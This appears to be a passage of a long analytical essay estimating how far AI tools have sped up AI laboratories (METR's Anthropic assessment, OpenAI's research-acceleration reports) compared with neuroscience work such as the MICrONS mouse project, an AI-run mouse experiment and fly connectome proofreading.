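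A survey doesn't require people to work without AI, but it relies on their guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, how AI affected their work. The median estimate of the speedup was 3x. METR asked about the value of the work in three ways: how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent without AI it would take to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Cadillac tasks would make the estimated speedup larger than the estimated increase in value, as it was here.

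The value figures may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect in 2025. On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, although an AI model guessed the salaries.

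On 30 November 2026, METR published its latest attempt, a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud that returns to random assignment but gives everyone the same task. Participants had to make a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further, run as fast as possible. They had eight hours of active working time and used either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Claude model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

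People worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 on this task, but no group worked without AI, so the pilot did not measure how much either model speeds people up compared with no AI. Multiplying 1.8 by the survey's figures would not give Fable 5's speedup over no AI either, because the survey covered whole jobs, while the pilot covered a single task scored on speed, which is close to the ideal case for an agent. The pilot also counted only the hours that people actively worked, so it does not show how much sooner the faster script would have been ready in calendar time.

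## How much AI has sped up AI laboratories

How soon de novo AI reaches human level depends on how fast whole laboratories improve their models, which trials and surveys of individual workers cannot measure. METR and OpenAI published laboratory-level measurements in November 2026. METR's came from eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's from records of its own researchers' work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

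METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

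The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when models became available to most employees. Those dates are a better guide to progress than release dates, because a company can use a model internally long before releasing it, or never release it.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

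The public part of the evidence is mainly a capability index called AECI. This is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI assumes that a model of capability C will score about

σ(α(C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once, which puts models that took different tests on the same scale.

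METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

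A point on the index has no natural size, so equal gains may not be equally hard at different places on the scale. Suppose a company's best model goes from 100 to 115 in one year and from 115 to 144 in the next. The second year's gain is 29 points, 1.9 times the first year's. If the step from 130 to 144 is really only half as hard as other 14-point steps, the second year's gain shrinks to 22 points, 1.5 times the first year's.

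When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Possibly the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another possibility is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low. The index may also give more weight to tasks that coding agents do well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear account of how AECI differs from Epoch AI's index, but guesses that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks and depends less on advanced mathematics.

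### A lasting change or a single jump

Mythos, a model family above Anthropic's Opus line, arrived during the faster period. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and the underlying rate had not changed. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe. But dprkay, who redrew METR's chart in several ways, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

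Another objection is that coding agents may not have caused the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by pointing to an earlier break in the trend. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, and Anthropic's doubling may come from the same change in training methods, made later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because agents were not good enough in 2024.

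This is a serious alternative, and METR partly accepts it, judging that factors other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the pace has stayed high since. OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its own break, so a change in training methods could keep progress fast for a long time without help from agents.

### Separating AI from computing power and staff

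METR first asked whether the acceleration came from Anthropic using more computing power to train its models. Training compute growing at the same rate as before would not change the slope of the index. METR had the company's training data and was confident that faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration.

METR could not rule out staff growth as clearly. It had headcount figures, but one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR subjectively estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

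A doubling that is 80% due to AI does not mean that AI has doubled the pace. If the pace is R times the old one and AI supplies a share p of the increase, then without AI the pace would still be 1 + (1 − p)(R − 1) times the old one. The speed-up from AI is therefore

R / [1 + (1 − p)(R − 1)].

With R = 2 and p = 0.8, the pace without AI would be 1.2 and the speed-up about 1.7.

Even METR's 80% may be too high, because the compute used for research experiments may have grown faster even if training compute did not. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers U times as productive, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. In Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, progress would then rise by a factor of U, but the labour term alone would give only U^0.55, which is 55%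 of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

The correction is right if Anthropic would have bought the extra chips anyway. But if it bought them because the tools sped up its researchers, who then had more ideas to test, the chips' effect should count towards the speed-up in a comparison of when two programmes will finish.

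### How fast the researchers would have to be

Estimates for individual researchers provide another check on a laboratory-wide figure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from the doubling. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If larger runs accounted for a third of the earlier pace and haven't sped up, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If larger runs accounted for half, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good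 ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar number in informal emoji polls on Slack. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right given how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025.

Kwa's estimate from lines of code is much lower. Researchers who were 2.83 times as fast would make algorithms improve 1.77 times as fast, which by Cotra's first step means overall progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Kwa's estimate covers only help with coding in the second quarter of 2026, and the models have improved since, but the gap is still large. Even if AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast instead of twice as fast, by Cotra's method researchers would have to be at least four times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting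 harder to find. So either researchers have sped up far more than Kwa's estimate, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

Anthropic's estimates rose during the year. In April it said the acceleration due to AI was "well short" of a doubling, in a passage that Kwa quotes. Benzinga (2026) reported that its August Risk Report described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

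Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold by 15 July. The review relies on much of the same internal data as METR's main assessment, so it adds little independent support.

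### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research.

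Outsiders can replot the index and argue about its slope, as dprkay did, but they can't check the 80% figure because METR's reasons for it are redacted. Even full publication might not settle the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

The process also had smaller problems. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions.

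The restriction to well-specified tasks matters more for the size of the speed-up. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be graded, so a laboratory could double its progress on those while improving much more slowly at choosing research directions. METR's later tests suggest this pattern. Newsroom America reported that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design useful evaluations. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, so the recent slope depends heavily on the few tasks that remain hard.

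### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published two reports titled *Research acceleration*. The November 2026 report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs are the use of agents, the cost of that use relative to human labour, and how researchers spend their time. The process measures cover research activity and researchers' own views of AI. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments, and a capability index called OpenAI ECI. Only the index measures how good the models are. Code and experiments are intermediate products, and researchers can produce more of them without producing a better model.

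OpenAI found that agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates varied widely around that average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

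With a success rate of 46%, people must still do 54% of the work by hand if failed attempts leave nothing useful. The speed-up on such tasks therefore can't exceed 1/0.54, or about 1.9, even if agents work instantly. If a task takes three hours by hand, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes 45 minutes, the average time with an agent is 0.75 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.3. Researchers can do better by working on something else while the agent runs, or by delegating only the kinds of task at which agents usually succeed.

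The choice of tasks also affects the success rate. Researchers presumably delegate tasks they think an agent can do. As agents improve, researchers will delegate harder tasks, so the success rate could stay flat even if the agents became much more useful.

To judge whether agents' tasks had succeeded, OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, used an AI classifier to find tasks with an identifiable outcome and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting those tasks as the agents' own work would overstate how much people can leave to agents.

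### Why more activity need not mean more discoveries

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents at public prices, and those at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000. Udinmwen puts the highest spending in the November report at $23,000 a day.

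The total of 3.1 agent-workdays includes the time of subagents, which other agents start, and counts time whether or not the work succeeds, so it should not be read as 3.1 extra researchers. If four agents each spend an hour looking for the same fix, together they add half a workday to the total, even if only one of them finds it.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its available computing power grew significantly over the same period, and it does not separate the effect of that growth from the effect of AI tools. That summer, security restrictions cut the computing allocated to experiments with its Astra models by 59.2% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. When freed chips are reused this quickly, another experiment usually has to take chips from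 something else.

Extra experiments are also likely to be less valuable on average. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. They would have skipped the least promising ones. Suppose a team used to run ten experiments a month, each with a one-in-five chance of a useful result, and now runs 90 more, each with a one-in-fifty chance. It runs ten times as many experiments, but its expected number of useful results rises only from 2 to 3.8 a month.

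Agents can help in ways that counts of code and experiments don't measure. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell and one team stopped holding them. Getting help from agents instead probably saves waiting as well as labour. But high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

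### Where the two agree, and what else to measure

METR and OpenAI both describe laboratories in which AI does much of the work but people still direct it. METR reports that AI working on its own cannot yet add much to the most important stages of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers have seen early signs that it soon might. OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, activity has grown much more than anyone estimates overall progress has.

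Neither METR nor OpenAI measured the speed-up directly, because neither observed a laboratory working without AI. METR compared Anthropic with itself at an earlier time, when the company's methods, staff and computing power were all different. OpenAI's September report gives no figure for overall acceleration. The figures cover two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which control the underlying data, sell coding agents and have strong reasons to use them heavily.

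Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics that could fill some of these gaps. Besides the records of time and spending mentioned earlier, they want companies to run randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI, and to log how far they rely on AI in high-stakes decisions. Outsiders could estimate headcounts and the distribution of computing power from public sources, and governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry totals. No metric is enough alone. For example, a rising share of spending on computing might mean that AI is replacing labour, or only that chips have become better value for money.

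Companies could also improve the surveys they already run. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk. It recommended a larger sample, different framing, more detailed answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning. OpenAI includes time use and labour costs among its inputs, which is a step towards what Chan and colleagues suggest. For a comparison with neuroscience, the most useful addition would be a record of research compute alongside researchers' time, because that would test Tadepalli's objection.

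### A range for the speed-up

The formula for AI's contribution turns the competing estimates into speed-ups:

| Assumption | Pace relative to earlier | Share due to AI | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Index with all developers' models | 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| Doubling, half of it due to AI | 2.0 | 50% | 1.3 |
| Doubling, with METR's share | 2.0 | 80% | 1.7 |
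| Doubling, all of it due to AI | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| High figure that would not surprise METR | 3.0 | 80% | 2.1 |

A defensible range for the speed-up in AI development in autumn 2026 is a factor of 1.3 to 2, with about 1.6 as a central guess. Kwa's code-based estimate, which converts to 1.4 or 1.5, falls within this range. The true value could be lower if nostalgebraist is right that a change in training methods explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, or higher if the redacted evidence is as strong as METR believes. The range is based on the assumptions that Anthropic is typical of the leading laboratories and that progress on gradable tasks carries over to other research work. If AI is improving more slowly at judgement and choosing research directions, the speed-up towards human-level AI is probably in the lower half of the range.

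## Neuroscience experiments and what AI tools do to them

Most steps in the experiments that emulation depends on are performed on an animal or a piece of tissue. For example, the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) recorded tens of thousands of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue, about a cubic millimetre. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) gives the mouse's dates and the length of almost every later step.

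The MICrONS team had to record neural activity and map wiring in the same mouse. In flies, a type of neuron often consists of a few cells that behave alike in every individual, so researchers can usually combine one fly's wiring with another fly's recordings. In mammals, a type of neuron includes a huge number of cells that respond to different things. The team therefore had to finish recording from the living mouse before anyone could start mapping its wiring.

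### From a live mouse to a wiring map

The mouse came from a strain engineered so that its excitatory neurons, which make other cells more likely to fire, light up when active. When it was 64 days old, the team at Baylor College of Medicine cut a round hole 4 mm across in its skull, sealed the hole with glass and cemented on a steel washer to hold the head still under a microscope. The team operated on 31 mice in all and continued with eight, but sliced the brain of only one. It chose the eight based partly on how well they recovered, how clear a view the blood vessels left and how well the tissue later took up the stain.

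Recording began 11 days after surgery and took six days. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head fixed and watched a screen with its left eye. The screen showed moving patterns and ten-second clips from films such as *The Matrix*, sports videos and computer-generated scenes. The team completed 19 sessions of about 84 minutes each and used 14 of them, or about 20 hours of viewing.

In most sessions the microscope recorded four depths of cortex, imaging each neuron 6.3 times a second. Over the 14 sessions it recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons, though never all at once. The team showed six of the clips ten times in every session to check how consistently each neuron responded.

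The mouse then went by overnight air freight to the Allen Institute in Seattle. When it was 87 days old, technicians pumped fixative through its blood vessels to preserve the brain. They cut out a slab 1.2 mm thick and left it in more fixative for 12 to 48 hours. Baths of osmium, lead and other chemicals, which make cell membranes visible to an electron microscope, took another 11 hours, not counting the rinses. Removing the water took four hours. The slab then spent at least a day in each of five resin baths, some diluted with solvent, and four days in an oven while the resin hardened. The whole process takes at least ten days.

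An automatic knife cut the hardened block into 27,972 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. People watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop the machine if it started losing slices. They still lost two runs of consecutive slices, one of them when the knife bumped the block. As a result, the team left the first 7,931 slices (28%) out of the reconstruction.

Five electron microscopes photographed the slices over about six months, producing two petabytes of images. Software aligned the images and traced the cells. People had to correct the tracing and match cells in the images to cells in the recordings.

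| Step | Time in MICrONS | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before surgery | 64 days | Keeping adult mice ready |
| Surgery to first recording | 11 days | Tighter scheduling, down to the time needed for recovery |
| Recording | 6 days | Getting more information from each hour |
| Last recording to fixation | 7 days | Tighter scheduling |
| Fixing, staining and embedding | at least 10 days | Faster chemistry |
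| Slicing | 12 days | Dividing the tissue among several machines |
| Electron microscopy | about 6 months | More microscopes |
| Tracing, correction and analysis | years | AI tools |

### What could shorten each wait

AI tools can help most with labour and analysis. Bae and colleagues say that proofreading and analysis took people more hours than anything else. A smaller task was matching the recorded cells to the wiring map. Experts matched 19,181 cells by hand, and a program then matched 84,198. Its matches agreed with the experts' 83% of the time. A second program, using only the pattern of blood vessels, did about as well. When both programs produced the same match, it agreed with the experts' match 89% of the time.

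Automating some kinds of labour saves no calendar time. If software had monitored the knife, the team would not have had to stay awake to do it, but the slicing would still have taken 12 days.

AI is also less useful when laboratories store their data in incompatible ways. An essay in *AI in neuroscience*, a series from the news site The Transmitter, points out that the first large general-purpose models of brain data exist because some areas of neuroscience had slowly agreed on common standards. It argues that AI cannot reach that agreement for the other areas.

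Money could shorten the microscopy. The work took five microscopes six months, so 50 could have finished it in about 18 days. Money also pays for spare animals. The team could prepare its 31 mice over the same period, whereas preparing them one after another, at 23 days each from surgery to fixation, would have taken almost two years. Bae and colleagues see no fundamental technical obstacle to producing more data of this kind, and they say the largest cost is human labour. A tool that replaces some of that labour could therefore let a poorly funded field afford more mice and microscopes.

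The remaining time is serial, so adding people doesn't shorten it. Resin takes four days to harden, and breeding takes longer. If a team needs a new mouse strain and starts by mating two existing ones, it will wait about 12 weeks for an animal as old as this one was at surgery, including about three weeks of pregnancy. Combining several genes can take several generations. Human neurons grown from stem cells need months to mature. If a mouse takes three weeks to learn a task, a study of how its synapses change over that time will take at least three weeks.

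Serial time was a small part of the MICrONS project. The paper appeared in April 2025, about 88 months after the mouse was born, and the steps up to the end of microscopy add up to about nine and a half months. If AI had done everything else instantly, the project would have gone about nine times as fast. That figure overstates how much AI could speed up the next project, because the 88 months include gaps between steps and time spent inventing methods that a second team could reuse without AI. The publication date is also a poor guide to when the data became useful.

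The serial steps matter more when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A laboratory with adult mice ready, 50 microscopes and instant analysis would still need nine weeks per experiment: 23 days from surgery to fixation, ten for staining, 12 for slicing and 18 for microscopy. Ten such experiments in a row would take 21 months, while ten of the recommendation-system experiments, at a median of 3.54 hours each, would take a day and a half. If the laboratory could plan all ten in advance, it could run them together and finish in nine weeks, given enough equipment. So the field's speed-up depends heavily on how many times emulation researchers will need one animal's results to decide what to measure in the next.

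### Claude and a live mouse

Neuroscientists can use the machine learning loop on data they already have. *Neuroscientists using AI*, a collection of articles from The Transmitter, includes advice to turn a scientific question into concrete proposals that a program can check, set up automatic scoring and let the AI iterate. In late 2026 Exin Therapeutics, a San Francisco start-up, tried something similar with a living animal.

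Exin connected Claude Opus 5 to a box containing a mouse, four screens and a sound system, and asked it to build a computer model of that mouse. Gabriel Ocana-Santero, the company's co-founder and chief executive, published the results on X. According to *Claude Opus 5 взялся за клонирование живого мозга. Хватило 25 часов* (Antipov, 2026), Claude had 25 hours with the equipment over three nights. The researchers gave it no experimental plan, only safety limits such as a ban on rapid flashes, which can cause seizures.

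Claude received electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of the electrical activity in the mouse's brain, electromyography (EMG) recordings of the electrical activity in its muscles, and data on its movements from a motion sensor and an overhead camera. Before each round of trials, Claude used its model to predict the mouse's response. It then played the sounds or showed the images, compared the response with the prediction, revised the model and planned the next round. On the third night, it ran 2,185 trials and retrained the model 12 times.

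The researchers tested the model on 390 trials that were not in its training data. The correlation between the predicted probability of a response and how often the mouse responded that way was 0.95 for being startled, 0.91 for waking up and 0.78 for starting to move. 新智元's *Claude开始克隆大脑了！三夜造出“数字鼠”，黑客帝国既视感* (2026) also reports correlations for the signals themselves, of 0.93 for neck muscle activity, 0.88 for movement and 0.73 for EEG.

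These correlations can be high even when the model often mispredicts single trials. Suppose a quiet sound startles the mouse 20% of the time and a loud one 80%, and the model predicts exactly those probabilities. The correlation is then 1, but anyone using the model to guess whether the mouse will jump on a given trial will still be wrong a fifth of the time. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that always predicts half the true movement can score 1 too. Claude's model often underestimated the strength of the mouse's reactions. It was much better with sounds than with images, and according to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026), Ocana-Santero acknowledged that single responses and new stimuli remain hard to predict.

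The number of trials is not especially impressive. In 2018, a fixed playlist showed the mouse 464 clips and patterns in each 84-minute MICrONS session, or one every 11 seconds. If Claude's third night was a third of the 25 hours, it ran trials more slowly, at about one every 14 seconds.

La Vie Zine's *Exin Links Claude Opus 5 to Live Mouse Brain* (2026) places the experiment in an existing tradition of closed-loop neuroscience, in which live recordings determine what the animal sees or hears next. The experiment added Claude, a general-purpose language model, which chose the stimuli and also rewrote the experiment's model, on average about every 40 minutes on the third night. A team that analysed each night's data the next day would have had two chances to change course in the whole experiment.

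This could matter for emulation because time with a living animal is scarce. AI can't speed up the recording itself, but well-chosen stimuli might get as much information from one hour as a fixed list gets from two. Exin's experiment doesn't show whether Claude managed this, because nobody gave a second model the same number of hours of random stimuli, or stimuli chosen by a neuroscientist, and compared the predictions. Exin also used only one mouse, so even a large advantage might not hold for others.

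The measurements are also far from what an emulation needs. EEG follows fast changes better than the MICrONS microscope did, but each electrode picks up the combined activity of a great many neurons and cannot separate one cell's activity from its neighbour's. Countless combinations of neurons and synapses could produce the same EEG and the same jump, so even a perfect fit to these signals would not show which combination this mouse has.

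Exin calls its model a digital twin. In neuroscience, the term usually means a model trained on recordings from an animal's neurons to predict their responses to new input. Claude had no recordings of individual neurons. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it built a rough simulation of the mouse's reactions. An agent could run the same loop with a microscope that records single cells, but researchers would first have to perform surgery and wait before recording.

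An earlier Exin experiment involved a wait that AI could not shorten. In October the company had three AI models each direct a gene-therapy injection into the brain of a different mouse for an epilepsy study. According to 新智元, the AI could choose from 19 candidate therapies. It also picked the brain region, worked out coordinates from three papers and controlled the robotic arm that injected 250 nanolitres. Several weeks of checks on behaviour and brain activity were to follow, according to EconoTimes' *Exin Compares Three AI-Guided Gene-Therapy Procedures in Mice* (2026). If a person would have needed a day to do the planning and the checks take four weeks, instant planning would make the experiment only 1.04 times as fast.

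### Measurements of AI use in neuroscience

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI has sped up neuroscience, either across the field or in a single laboratory. The available surveys cover opinions and use of AI. In The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025), researchers said that computational neuroscience was advancing faster than other subfields. In The Transmitter's *SPECIAL REPORT 2025* (2025), AI and deep learning featured prominently among the tools that respondents considered the most transformative of the past five years.

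These answers fit the idea that AI mainly helps with analysis, but they are weak evidence for it. Computational neuroscience could also be growing because more people now enter the field from mathematics and physics. The same project analysed nearly 350,000 abstracts from five decades and found a rapid rise in work on AI and computational neuroscience, according to the summary in The Transmitter's *THE STATE OF NEUROSCIENCE*. But a count of topics doesn't measure whether any of them is moving faster per researcher.

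Other surveys measure use more directly. Yang and Delorme, in *AI Use in EEG Data Processing*, asked researchers how they process EEG data and what part AI plays. In a neighbouring field, Linardon, Messer and colleagues (2025), in *Role of large language models in mental health research*, surveyed 714 researchers in 42 countries about the tasks they give to language models and what stops them from using the tools more. The number of people who use a tool for a task doesn't show how much sooner they finish a study.

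The most precise figure is about writing. *AI Studies*, a page from Originality.ai, estimates that AI probably wrote 46.4% of the abstracts in neuroscience journals in 2025. Originality.ai sells software for detecting AI text, so it has an interest in a high number. Even if the estimate is right, writing the abstract is a tiny part of the work in a study that took a year of surgery and recording.

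Neuroscientists mostly describe using AI tools to work with text and data. INCF, a body that promotes data sharing in neuroscience, lists finding literature, labelling data and combining knowledge from different sources in its announcement *The Modern Neuroscience Lab in the Age of AI* (2026). These uses do not shorten the time an animal needs to recover.

The speed of research is harder to measure in neuroscience than at an AI company, because neuroscientists work in many separate laboratories. It would help if more papers gave dates in their methods sections, as MICrONS does. Researchers could then compare how long projects of similar size took from surgery to finished data before and after AI tools spread. They would have to account for funding, because the United States has recently cancelled neuroscience grants and awarded fewer new ones, which could slow the field even if AI made every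 researcher faster.

Until someone does this, the relative speed-up is the estimated 1.3 to 2 for AI development divided by a neuroscience speed-up that depends on the experiments chosen. Suppose AI doubled the pace of everything in the MICrONS project except the nine and a half months of animal, tissue and microscope work. The project would go 1.8 times as fast. With 1.6 for AI development, the relative speed-up would be 0.9, slightly in favour of neuroscience. Using the injection experiment's speed-up of 1.04 instead gives 1.5. These figures are for single projects and the doubling is invented, but the difference between the projects is real. AI tools may help emulation as much as they help AI development if the main delay is people tracing and analysing images, but they will help it much less if the main delay is getting results from living animals.

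## Mapping neural wiring from the worm to the mouse

AI has sped up tracing neurons through microscope images more than any other work in neuroscience. A connectome project needs a living animal only at the start, and better software can take over much of the tracing and proofreading that follow.

### From 302 neurons to 166,700

The first connectome dates from 1986 and covers the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. According to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026), the manual work took 16 years, or about 19 neurons a year. The next big steps were in fruit flies. A map of a larva's 3,000 neurons came out in 2023, followed by maps of an adult female's brain in 2024 and an adult male's brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) in September 2026.

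Mapping even an insect's wiring takes a lot of imaging. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). For the adult fly maps, software did the first round of tracing, and people then proofread the results.

| Map | Neurons | Human labour | Labour per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
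| Half of a female fly's brain, 2020 | 25,000 | 50–100 person-years | 4–8 hours |
| Whole female fly brain, 2024 | 140,000 | 33 person-years | about 28 minutes |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 44 person-years | about 32 minutes |

The last column assumes that a person-year is 2,000 hours. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) cites the labour estimate for the 2020 map. The figure for the female brain comes from *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), and the figure for the male from MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 33 person-years cover only the first version of the female map, and the 2020 map was mostly of the central brain, where neurons tend to be larger. Still, labour per neuron seems to have fallen steeply between 2020 and 2024 and hardly at all after that.

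Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of a finished neuron, including preparing and imaging the tissue, fell from about $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish, a 165-fold drop in about 40 years. Part of that drop came from faster microscopes rather than AI. Several teams have imaged a whole larval zebrafish brain, but they are still proofreading the results.

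### How software traces a neuron

Aligning the images produces a three-dimensional block of tiny cubes called voxels. Segmentation then assigns each voxel to a cell. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how Google's flood-filling networks do this one object at a time. The network starts from a single point inside a cell and works outwards, predicting which surrounding voxels belong to the same cell. When the object stops growing, the network starts again from a point not yet assigned to any object.

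The network can make two kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into separate pieces, which hides real connections. This can happen when a damaged slice makes an axon (the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals) appear to end. A merge error joins two different neurons, perhaps because the membrane between them is faint, and creates false connections.

Merge errors usually take more labour to fix than splits. Fixing a split means deciding which piece goes where, while fixing a merge means finding where the two cells were joined and cutting them apart, and several merges in a row can tangle many neurons together. Teams therefore set the software to be cautious about joining pieces. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes a procedure in which flood-filling networks first produced small fragments with almost no merges, and a second stage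 joined the fragments into more complete cells.

Cautious segmentation leaves many fragments. Huang and colleagues started with roughly 90 million segments in the male fly, or about 540 for every neuron, though many were tiny scraps that nobody needed to attach. At HHMI Janelia, the research campus in Virginia that led the project, proofreaders first cut apart the false merges. Then the software showed them pairs of fragments that might belong together, and they accepted or rejected each join. Finally, they searched for the neuron each loose fragment belonged to, which is slower because they don't know where to look. A proofreader completes about 200 of these searches a day.

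Huang and colleagues built a program called Autoproof, trained it on 40,000 joins that proofreaders had accepted or rejected, and tested it on 20,000 others, a fifth of which were correct. It found 90% of the correct joins, and about 90% of its picks were right. Proofreaders who looked only at its picks would therefore get 90% of the benefit for about 20% of the effort.

The team then ran Autoproof on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. It attached 200,000 of them without human approval, with an expected error rate below 3%. The same work would have taken about four person-years by hand.

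Autoproof made the map more complete, raising the share of synapses with an identified neuron on both sides by 1.3 percentage points. It didn't necessarily shorten the project by four person-years, because there were too many of these fragments to check by hand, and without the program they would probably have stayed loose.

### A decade for the map and two days for a game

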